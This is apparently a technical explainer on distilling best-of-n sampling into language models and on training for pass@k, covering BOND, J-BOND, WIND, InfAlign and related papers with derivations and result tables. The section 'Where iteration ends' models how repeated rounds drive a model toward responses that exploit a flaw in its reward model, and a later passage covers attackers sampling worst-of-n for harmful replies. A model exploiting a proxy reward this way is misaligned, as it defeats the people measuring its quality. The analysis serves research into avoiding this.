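To train towards π_n, BOND needs the reward quantile u(y) of each response the model produces. It estimates u(y) by drawing k responses to the same prompt from π_ref and taking the share that score no higher than y. With k = 16, the estimate for a response with a true quantile of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.075.

As in variational best-of-n, the estimate is least informative for the highest-scoring responses. With k = 16 samples, a true best-of-16 winner outscores all of them half the time and gets an estimate of 1.

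Sessa and colleagues also tried learning the quantile by training a second language model to predict whether a random reference response would score no higher than the given one, using one reference sample per prompt. At n = 8, this worked about as well as the sampled estimate. A learned model can generalize from similar prompts, while the sampled estimate is computed separately for each prompt.

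### Combining the two divergences

BOND minimizes a weighted average of the forward and backward KL, called the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) · KL(π_n‖π) + w · KL(π‖π_n), with w between 0 and 1.

The backward KL penalizes a model more for still producing poor responses, while the forward KL penalizes it more for leaving out good ones. For example, if a policy copies best-of-8 but never produces the responses that make up half of best-of-8's probability, its backward KL is only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while its forward KL is infinite.

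The forward part amounts to fine-tuning on best-of-n winners. The backward part is the objective of variational best-of-n, so ordinary reinforcement learning can optimize it. With continuous rewards, its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

∇KL(π‖π_n) = −(n−1) · E_π[∇log π(y) · (log u(y) − (1/(n−1)) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))].

The expectation is the gradient that REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, uses for the KL-regularized objective with reward log u and β = 1/(n−1). Sessa and colleagues subtract the average return of the other responses in the batch, which reduces the noise. (One intermediate line of their derivation divides the reward by n − 1 where it should multiply, but the final formula is right.)

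### A missing logarithm

Sessa and colleagues define the reward with a logarithm, but in the section on the backward KL they write that they use the estimated quantile itself. They probably left out the logarithm by mistake, since they include it in a later section and in the appendix. The omission appears in both the 2024 preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

If the code followed the printed version, the backward part would push the model toward a policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp((n−1)u(y)), which lies on the win-rate frontier but is closer to the reference than best-of-n is. At n = 8, this policy has a win rate of 0.858 at a KL divergence of 0.953 nats from the reference, compared with 0.889 at 1.204 nats for best-of-8.

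A fresh reference response scores below all 16 samples once in 17 times. Its estimated quantile is then zero, and the logarithm of that is minus infinity. An implementation has to set a minimum value for the estimate, but the paper does not describe one.

### The summarization experiments

Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The reference policy was a fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model. The reward model, also a T5, scored summaries on whether the article supported them. They trained with n = 4, 8 and 16 and with w = 0, 0.5 and 1. They estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt during training and 32 during evaluation.

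Training with w = 0.5 reduced both divergences from the best-of-n policy, while training on either one alone left the other higher. The average log quantile rose about as much with w = 0.5 as with the backward KL alone, and it rose less with the forward KL alone. This fits others' poor results from training on winners only. Like the training, the evaluation can't separate responses in the top few percent, because it uses only 32 samples.

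### Repeating best-of-2

A large n makes distillation harder in three ways. First, the forward part needs n draws per prompt to find a winner. Second, errors in the estimated quantile have a larger effect, because π_n depends on u^(n−1). If the estimate is 0.95 when the true quantile is 0.90, the response's target weight is too high by a factor of 2.25 at n = 16 and by a factor of about 10²⁴ at n = 1,024. Third, if n is too large for the reward model's accuracy, true quality falls.

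Iteration addresses the first two problems. If we draw n batches of n responses, keep the best of each batch, and then keep the best of those, we get the best of all n² responses. Applying best-of-n to the best-of-n policy therefore gives best-of-n², and M applications give best-of-n^M. With n = 2, ten rounds give best-of-1,024, but a prompt that appears in every round needs 20 draws instead of 1,024, plus the training between rounds.

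BOND implements this with an anchor, a copy of the model that starts as π_ref. In each round, the model learns to imitate best-of-n applied to the anchor, and then its weights are copied to the anchor. With continuous rewards and perfect training, each round of best-of-2 adds between 0.19 and 0.69 nats of KL divergence from π_ref, for a total of 5.93 nats after ten rounds. One round of best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under π_ref, but M rounds can make it up to n^M times as likely, so with enough rounds the model can move as far from π_ref as it could with reinforcement learning.

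On XSum, Sessa and colleagues compared iterated distillation at n = 2 and n = 4, updating the anchor every 1,000 steps, with single distillations at n = 4, 8 and 16. The single distillations levelled off, sooner for smaller n, while the iterated runs kept improving. All the runs had essentially the same trade-off between log quantile and KL, as one would expect if they were moving along the same family of best-of-n policies.

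### J-BOND, step by step

J-BOND is the practical version, with n = 2 and only three draws per prompt. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. For each prompt in the batch, draw one response from the current model and two from the anchor.
2. For the forward part, raise the log-probability of the better anchor response.
3. For the backward part, give the model's own response a reward of −log 16 ≈ −2.77 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
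4. Subtract log(π(y)/π_anchor(y)) from this reward and apply a policy-gradient update. The penalty has a coefficient of 1, because β = 1/(n−1) and n = 2.
5. Add a further KL penalty towards the anchor, with weight γ.
6. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction η of the way towards the model's.

The reward in step 3 replaces a direct estimate of the logarithm of a response's quantile u. That estimate is unusable with two samples, because the estimated quantile can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A response at quantile u scores below both anchor responses with probability (1−u)², so its average reward is −log 16·(1−u)², or about −2.77·(1−u)². Sessa and colleagues chose log 16 to make this average equal log u at the median. The two are close at the 10th percentile, where the average reward is −2.25 and log u is −2.30, but far apart at the 1st, where they are −2.72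 and −4.61.

A single reward is very noisy, but the policy gradient averages over many, so only the average reward determines the target. For the backward part alone, that target has a win rate of 0.676 against the anchor at a KL divergence of 0.209 nats, close to best-of-2's 0.667 at 0.193 nats. The main difference is that the target leaves the very worst response with 12% of its probability under the anchor, whereas best-of-2 would remove almost all of it.

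The moving anchor also keeps the reward informative. When the model and the anchor are the same, the model's response scores below both anchor samples a third of the time. Against a fixed π_ref, a much improved model would rarely score below both samples, so nearly every reward would be 0.

The extra penalty in step 5 makes the model move less in each round. If only the backward part is used, with the exact log quantile as its reward, a round becomes best-of-(1 + 1/(1+γ)) instead of best-of-2. At γ = 1, ten rounds then reach about best-of-58 instead of best-of-1,024. The pseudocode in both versions of the paper gives this penalty's gradient the wrong sign, which would push the model away from the anchor. In the experiments, a larger γ slowed the model's movement, so the code presumably has the right sign.

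### Results on Gemma

Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open models Gemma 2B and 7B for conversation. Moving the anchor slightly at every step (η = 0.02) gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with a much lower KL divergence. A larger η raised the reward faster, and a larger γ improved the trade-off between reward and KL. On the 7B model, w = 0.5 gave the best trade-off of the five values tested from 0 to 1.

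The main baseline was REINFORCE on the ordinary KL-regularized objective, with β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than all four baseline runs, and its KL divergence grew linearly with the number of steps. The theory predicts this, since each later round adds about 0.69 nats.

The table compares the best checkpoints of the 7B model. The first three rows give scores from Google's Gemini, which rated the answers against another model's on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

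| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The paper calls the improvement consistent and significant but gives no margins of error. The GSM8K gain is too large to be due to the particular questions in the test. The differences in the judge's scores and on the last two benchmarks are so small that another training run might reverse them.

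J-BOND differs from the baseline in its reward, its divergence and its anchor, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped. In a second, narrower comparison, Sessa and colleagues ran the method from *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, which uses only the backward KL and a fixed reference, with n from 4 to 512. J-BOND again had the better trade-off. But they replaced that method's quantile estimates with J-BOND's two-sample reward, which is nearly flat for good responses. With this reward, the target at n = 512 has a win rate of about 0.985, roughly that of best-of-66. The original method, with hundreds of stored samples per prompt, might have done better.

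The 2024 preprint reports that J-BOND was used to train the released Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 models. The ICLR version leaves this out. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 used an improved version of BOND, together with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP, which averages the weights of several policies. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention BOND, but it describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new thinking mode. This suggests that Google still uses some form of the method.

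### Where iteration ends

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that iterated best-of-n converges to π_ref restricted to the highest-reward responses if nothing keeps the policy close to π_ref. The tilted policy has the same limit as β goes to zero. In the earlier example of three responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the probability of the best response rises from 0.1 to 0.19 after one round of best-of-2, 0.57 after three and 0.97 after five.

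Convergence takes few rounds even when the best response is extremely rare, because n doubles each round. A response with probability e^(−100) would become likely after about 145 rounds if each round worked perfectly. A real model would probably never sample such a response, so training could favour it only by generalizing from other responses.

The highest reward here is the proxy reward. In the earlier example where 1% of reference responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, perfect rounds of best-of-2 would have these effects:

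| Rounds | Equivalent n | Share of flawed responses | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.077 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.275 | 0.703 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.724 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Sessa and colleagues say an advantage of J-BOND is that it doesn't require choosing a regularization strength in advance. One still has to choose when to stop, and in this example the model is worse than the reference just four rounds after its best point. Saving checkpoints makes the choice easier, provided someone can measure the true reward.

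J-BOND's extra penalty pulls the model towards the anchor, but the anchor also keeps moving, so a larger γ delays the collapse without preventing it.

### How errors accumulate

Iterative distillation is much less sensitive to noise in the quantile estimates than a single distillation with a large n. If each estimate of log u has an error of typical size s, distilling best-of-1,024 directly multiplies that error by 1,023. Over ten rounds of best-of-2, the errors add up to about 3.2s if they are independent, or 10s if the same error recurs in every round.

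However, later rounds don't correct earlier mistakes, because each round takes the anchor as its starting distribution. If training has made some response too common, the next round builds on that. Incomplete training also compounds, so if every round achieves only best-of-1.8 instead of best-of-2, ten rounds reach best-of-357 instead of best-of-1024. The number of rounds therefore doesn't reliably show how far the model has moved from π_ref, and the KL divergence has to be estimated from samples, as for any trained policy.

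### Iteration as a game

Yang, Mei and colleagues also analyse a version of the iteration that, after each round, mixes the new policy with the previous one and with π_ref by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. This process converges to an equilibrium. When an opponent plays the equilibrium policy, playing the same policy maximizes the average log-probability of scoring at least as high as the opponent, minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref.

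With continuous rewards, this equilibrium has a closed form. Suppose the opponent is best-of-m. A response at quantile u beats it with probability u^m, so the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y)·u(y)^(m/β). This is best-of-m again if m/β = m − 1, which gives m = β/(β − 1). The equilibrium is therefore best-of-2 when β = 2 and best-of-11 when β = 1.1. When β is 1 or less, no finite m works, and the policy keeps moving towards the highest-reward responses, limited only by the fact that there are finitely many responses.

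The logarithm makes this game hard to optimize from samples, so the paper replaces the log-probability of winning with the probability itself. It calls the resulting problem WIND, for win rate dominance. For small β, the paper proves that the two equilibria are close. The total absolute difference between their probabilities is at most

4 · (number of responses below the top) · exp(−p/(4β)),

where p is the probability that π_ref gives to the top-scoring responses. In the three-response example, guaranteeing a difference below 0.01 takes a β below about 0.004. For a language model with a vast number of responses and a tiny p, the β required is so small that both policies have practically collapsed onto the top responses.

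At practical values of β, the WIND policy can be a poor choice for beating π_ref. With continuous rewards and β = 0.1, its win rate against π_ref is 0.900 at a divergence of 2.70 nats, while best-of-9 has the same win rate at 1.31 nats. WIND's extra divergence comes from distinguishing among excellent responses, which helps against an equally strong opponent but makes little difference against π_ref.

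The training algorithm uses little compute. It draws two responses per prompt from the current model, has a judge compare them, and fits the model's log-probabilities to a target that includes the result. One noisy comparison per response is enough because a squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets. The convergence guarantee includes an error term of 2δ/β nats, where δ is the judge's largest error on any pair of responses. A judge that confidently picks the wrong winner for even one pair has δ = 1. At β = 0.1, this makes the error term 20 nats and the guarantee useless. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the judge's errors could do far less damage in practice.

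Yang, Mei and colleagues compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, another self-play method. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each, with a small preference model as the judge. The table gives the scores after the last iteration.

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
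| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

WIND improved or held steady from one iteration to the next on every test, and it took less time to generate its training data. Most score differences were small. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, a score near 76% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the gap between WIND and J-BOND. The J-BOND variant also ran in code adapted from SPPO's, so the original algorithm may perform better than this result suggests.

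## How should a model be trained if best-of-n will be applied to it afterwards?

The model should be trained to maximize the expected reward of the best of n draws from it, minus the usual KL penalty. The tilted policy π*_β maximizes the KL-regularized reward of a single draw, so it is generally the wrong target when a selector will choose among several draws. Distillation, by contrast, is meant to make selection unnecessary. Training for selection usually makes a single draw somewhat worse, and how much it helps depends on the selector.

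### Why selection rewards varied attempts

Suppose a model can use two methods for a type of problem. Method A solves 60% of the problems and method B solves the other 40%, but the model can't predict which will work. With one attempt, it should always use A. With eight attempts and a selector that identifies correct answers, always using A still solves 60%, because every attempt fails on the same problems. If the model instead picks a method at random for each attempt, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but eight attempts together solve 99.6% of the problems.

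The same thing can happen on a single prompt when rewards are continuous. With one draw each, a policy that always earns a reward of 0.6 beats one that earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. With best-of-eight, the first policy still earns 0.6 and the second averages 0.94.

### How standard training narrows a model's attempts

With pass/fail rewards, the standard measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the original model's level.

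Training can't raise pass@1 and lower pass@k on the same prompt, because pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, which rises with the prompt's success rate p. If average pass@1 rises while average pass@k falls, success must have become more likely on some prompts and less likely on others. For example, a model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@8 of 94%. If training raises its success rate to 95% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises from 30% to 57% but pass@8 falls to 60%.

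Maximizing expected reward alone doesn't encourage a model to keep its variety, because always returning the same correct answer scores as well as returning many different ones. The tilted policy, which is optimal under a KL penalty, keeps that variety, but a network usually can't represent it exactly, so in practice the objective ranks imperfect policies. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference policy's proportions among the correct responses. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response. For any β below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the KL-regularized objective.

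### The objective for n draws

The new objective is

E[max(r(y₁), …, r(y_n))] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y₁, …, y_n drawn independently from π.

For pass/fail rewards, the first term is 1 − (1−p)^n on each prompt. Differentiating with respect to the model's weights gives

n(1−p)^(n−1) · ∇p.

Standard training follows ∇p, so training for best-of-n only changes how much each prompt counts. The table shows the factor n(1−p)^(n−1).

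| Success rate p | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 7.46 | 23.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 3.83 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

A prompt that the model almost never solves still contributes little to the gradient, because ∇p is tiny there. If a single logit controls p, the full gradient is n·p·(1−p)^n, which is largest at p = 1/(n+1), or about 11% for n = 8, compared with 50% for standard training.

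When the training objective accounts for best-of-n, the optimal policy stays much closer to the reference. For a prompt with a reference pass rate of 10% and β = 0.1, the ordinary tilted policy passes 99.96% of the time at a divergence of 2.30 nats. The optimal policy for best-of-8 has a divergence of 0.34 nats and passes only 42% of the time on a single sample, but 98.6% of the time with best-of-8. Training further, to the tilted policy, would add almost two nats of divergence and raise the best-of-8 pass rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

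### InfAlign: a new reward for the same training

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this objective that uses win rate. The trained model and the reference model each produce a response through the same inference procedure, such as best-of-n, and the objective is the trained model's win rate minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). The penalty applies to the model before selection because people may also use the model without that procedure. Penalizing the divergence between the selected outputs instead would reduce the problem to ordinary alignment after a change of variables.

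Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary KL-regularized training solves this problem if the reward is transformed in the right way. A response's transformed reward is the derivative of the win rate with respect to that response's probability, evaluated at the optimal policy.

For best-of-n without ties, let F(u) be the share of the trained model's responses whose reference quantile is at most u. The best of n such responses is at or below u with probability F(u)^n, and the reference model's best response has quantile density n·u^(n−1). The win rate is therefore

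1 − n ∫₀¹ F(u)^n · u^(n−1) du.

Adding probability at quantile u raises F(v) for every v above u, so the derivative is

Φ(u) = −n² ∫_u^1 F(v)^(n−1) · v^(n−1) dv.

The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(Φ(u)/β). The reward and F depend on each other, so Balashankar and colleagues solve the two equations by iteration. They note that iteration might not reach the optimum in general. With best-of-n, any policy that satisfies both equations is the unique optimum, because the win rate is concave in F and the KL penalty is strictly convex.

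When the trained model is still close to the reference, we can set F(v) = v, which makes the reward proportional to u^(2n−1). This is the probability that a response at quantile u outscores the other n−1 draws in its own batch and all n of the opponent's. For n = 4, moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 26 times as much reward as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

The practical method has three steps:

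1. Calibrate. Draw 100 responses per prompt from π_ref and use them to estimate each new response's calibrated reward.
2. Transform. Apply a function that suits the inference procedure to this estimate. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues use exp(10u), which does almost as well as the exact solution.
3. Train. Run ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning (here PPO) on the transformed reward.

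Without ties, the win rate and the KL divergence of the optimal policy depend only on the transformation, β and n, so one can compare transformations on random numbers before training anything. The table does this for n = 4, with β chosen for each reward so that the KL divergence is 0.636 nats, the same as for best-of-4 from the reference.

| Reward in training | Single-draw win rate | Best-of-4 win rate |
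|---|---|---|
| log u (best-of-n distillation) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| u (best for a single draw) | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| exp(10u) | 0.740 | 0.896 |

Training with exp(10u) increases the density at the top of the quantile range about 14.5-fold but leaves the worst responses with 46% of their original probability. Best-of-n selection will usually discard these responses, so increasing the KL divergence to remove them would be wasteful. A user who draws only one response will sometimes see them, though, and the single-draw win rate is six percentage points lower than when training with u.

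Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-S, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and Reddit summaries. The judge was a larger model that agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs. For best-of-4, the method's win rates were up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries than those of the best competing method among PPO on the raw reward, IPO, BoNBoN and BOND. Part of these gains may come from calibration, because calibration without further transformation beat the same competitors on ordinary win rate for helpfulness.

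The exponential also magnifies errors in the estimate of the quantile u. With 100 samples, the estimate for a response at the 95th percentile has a standard error of about 0.022, and an error of that size changes exp(10u) by about 24%.

An attacker who samples a model n times and keeps the most harmful reply is using worst-of-n. To prepare a model for this, the training reward has to be steep at the low end. Balashankar and colleagues use −exp(−10u) for n = 4, which raised worst-of-4 win rates on harmlessness by up to 5%. Training with exp(10u) would prepare a model poorly for such an attacker, because the model would still produce many of its worst responses.

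### Training with the selector in the loop

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, by Yinlam Chow and colleagues at Google, includes best-of-n in the training objective for both supervised and reinforcement learning. Because choosing a maximum is not differentiable, they approximate the best-of-n policy by π(y)·exp(λQ(y))/Z, where Q(y) is the win rate of y against the model's own draws and λ grows roughly in proportion to n. This is the win-rate-optimal form, which comes very close to best-of-n at equal KL divergence.

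The supervised variant maximizes the log-probability that best-of-n would return an expert's response:

log π(y) + λQ(y) − log Z.

The model only has to produce the expert response sometimes, provided the selector then picks it, so that response doesn't have to be the model's most likely output. One drawback is that the objective rewards imitation even where the model could do better, because a draw that outscores the expert response makes best-of-n less likely to return the expert response.

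The reinforcement-learning variant samples a response using best-of-n and scores it with the true reward. A learned verifier can select the response, in which case training accounts for the verifier's errors. The update makes responses that the verifier would have ranked above the selected response less likely if the selected response is correct, and more likely if it is wrong.

For pass/fail rewards with a perfect selector, Chow and colleagues also derive a gradient with one term for correct selected answers and another for incorrect ones. Their theorem adds the two terms, which gives n(1−p)^(n−1)·∇p, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt, but their pseudocode subtracts the second. The resulting update still raises the success rate on each prompt, but it multiplies the prompt's weight by an extra factor of (2−p)/p, which is 19 at p = 0.1 and 3 at p = 0.5. If their code follows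 the pseudocode, this could contribute to the instability they report at large n. A second version, which learns only from correct answers, has the right weights.

They trained Gemma 2B on 12,000 competition problems from MATH and tested it on another 500. For code, they trained on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and tested on another (HumanEval).

| Test | Before | After | Selector in training |
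|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, single draw | 22% | 26% | Learned verifier |
| MATH, best-of-32 with the learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% | Learned verifier |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% | True correctness |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% | True correctness |

Standard reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH and lowered pass@16 on HumanEval to 59.8%. Ordinary supervised training on solutions from a larger model made Gemma 2B worse. The variant of supervised training for best-of-32 improved its best-of-n accuracy.

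The test sets are small, and the gain on HumanEval amounts to nine of its 164 problems. The first two rows also complicate the explanation that training for selection works by encouraging variety. The single draw and best-of-32 each improved by about four points, so selection added 4.8 points both before and after training.

### Training directly for pass@k

Work on pass@k since 2025 has mostly concerned how to estimate its gradient from a limited number of samples. Suppose training draws m responses to a prompt and c of them are correct. A standard unbiased estimate of pass@k is the share of all groups of k responses that contain at least one correct one:

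1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) extends this averaging to the gradient. In its simplest version, every response in a group gets credit for the group's best reward. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, and it gives a poor response credit when a good one happens to be in the same group, a problem *RSPO* (2025) calls hitchhiking.

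A better version credits each response with the amount by which a group's best reward would fall without it, averaged over all possible groups of k responses. With pass/fail rewards, a correct response then gets credit only from groups in which it is the only correct one. If two of eight responses are correct and k = 4, each correct response is the only correct one in 20 of the 70 possible groups, so its credit is 20/70 ≈ 0.29. The credit falls to 1/70 if five are correct and to zero if six are. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same weights, up to a constant factor, by differentiating pass@k and estimating the chance that the other k−1 attempts all fail.

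An earlier method by Tang and colleagues covers only the case k = m, where a correct response earns credit only if all the others fail. Averaging over smaller groups gives a learning signal on many more batches. With both methods, the credit is never negative, so it doesn't average to zero. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose expected credit is zero, to make training more stable.

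Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on MATH with different values of k. They also tried standard training with an entropy bonus, which encourages variety more directly.

| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 4 | 21.3 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, entropy bonus | 20.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
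| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 1 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 4 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entropy bonus | 48.5 | 57.0 | 58.2 |

Training for k = 8 raised pass@16 by five to six points and lowered pass@1 by about two. The pass@16 gains are well outside the reported margins of error of 0.5 to 0.9 points, but the pass@1 losses are less clear. The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 about as much but raised pass@16 by less than two points. Variety seems to help more when it leads to correct answers than when it is encouraged for its own sake.

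### Why the single draw can get worse

Training a model to improve pass@k can lower its pass@1, even though the two objectives have gradients in the same direction on every prompt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the weights that all prompts share. An update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another, and pass@k training gives hard prompts much more influence when prompts conflict.

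Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on one prompt and 10% on another, and the only available update changes these rates to 47% and 11%. Average pass@1 falls from 30% to 29%, while average pass@8 rises from 78.3% to 80.0%. Training for pass@8 would therefore make this update, but standard training would not.

Barakat and colleagues prove that the average pass@1 and pass@k gradients conflict exactly when the prompts' agreement with the pass@1 gradient, weighted by k(1−p)^(k−1), is negative on average. This depends on the model and the prompts, so training for pass@k doesn't always lower pass@1. For instance, Chow and colleagues' verifier-trained model improved on single draws. Walder and Karkhanis suggest changing k during training, which they report often gives strong pass@1 and large gains in pass@k. They also report that training for a larger k made progress on hard problem sets where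 standard training had stalled.

The loss matters when users sometimes get only one sample. Barakat and colleagues mention that this can happen when cost or response time is limited, or when a prompt has no reliable verifier.

### How much depends on the chosen n

A model trained for one n is not the best for another. In Walder and Karkhanis's tests with k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 attempts, the model trained for each k had the highest pass@k for that k, on both Gemma and Llama. *RSPO* points out that if a model's success rate on a prompt is 50%, ten attempts all fail less than once in a thousand times, so training for k = 10 gives almost no reward for raising that rate further. With only two attempts, however, both fail a quarter of the time.

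InfAlign's results were less sensitive to this choice than Chow and colleagues' results. In InfAlign, the reward exp(5u) worked better for best-of-2 and exp(10u) for best-of-4, but both beat the competing methods at n = 2, 4 and 32. When Chow and colleagues trained their pass/fail variants with 16 draws instead of 32, pass@32 on MATH was 58% to 60%, no better than the untrained model's.

### When the selector makes mistakes

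Pass@k measures success with a selector that always finds a correct answer if one exists. Unit tests can come close to this, but a learned verifier may not. In the example with two methods, suppose the selector finds a correct answer with probability s if one exists, and otherwise returns a random draw. With eight attempts, mixing the methods succeeds with probability about 0.5 + 0.496s, which is better than always using method A only if s is above 0.2.

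Chow and colleagues' figures for the untrained Gemma 2B suggest that s can be low. A single draw was correct 22% of the time, and 32 draws included a correct answer 60% of the time, but the answer chosen by the learned verifier was correct only 26.8% of the time. The verifier thus achieved about 13% of the possible improvement. With a selector that weak, the model in the example should always use method A.

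More variety also gives a weak verifier more chances to be wrong. When Chow and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, pass@n kept rising with n, but accuracy with the learned verifier fell as n grew, and fell faster at higher temperatures. They suggest that the extra randomness produced more bad answers, some of which the verifier wrongly rated as good.

Training with the selector used in deployment reduces this problem. Chow and colleagues trained some variants on true correctness and one with a learned verifier. When the verifier selected the answers, the variants trained on true correctness improved accuracy much less than the one trained with the verifier. The verifier-trained variant did not significantly improve pass@n, however. Replacing the verifier after training could therefore lose part of the gain, even if the new one is more accurate.
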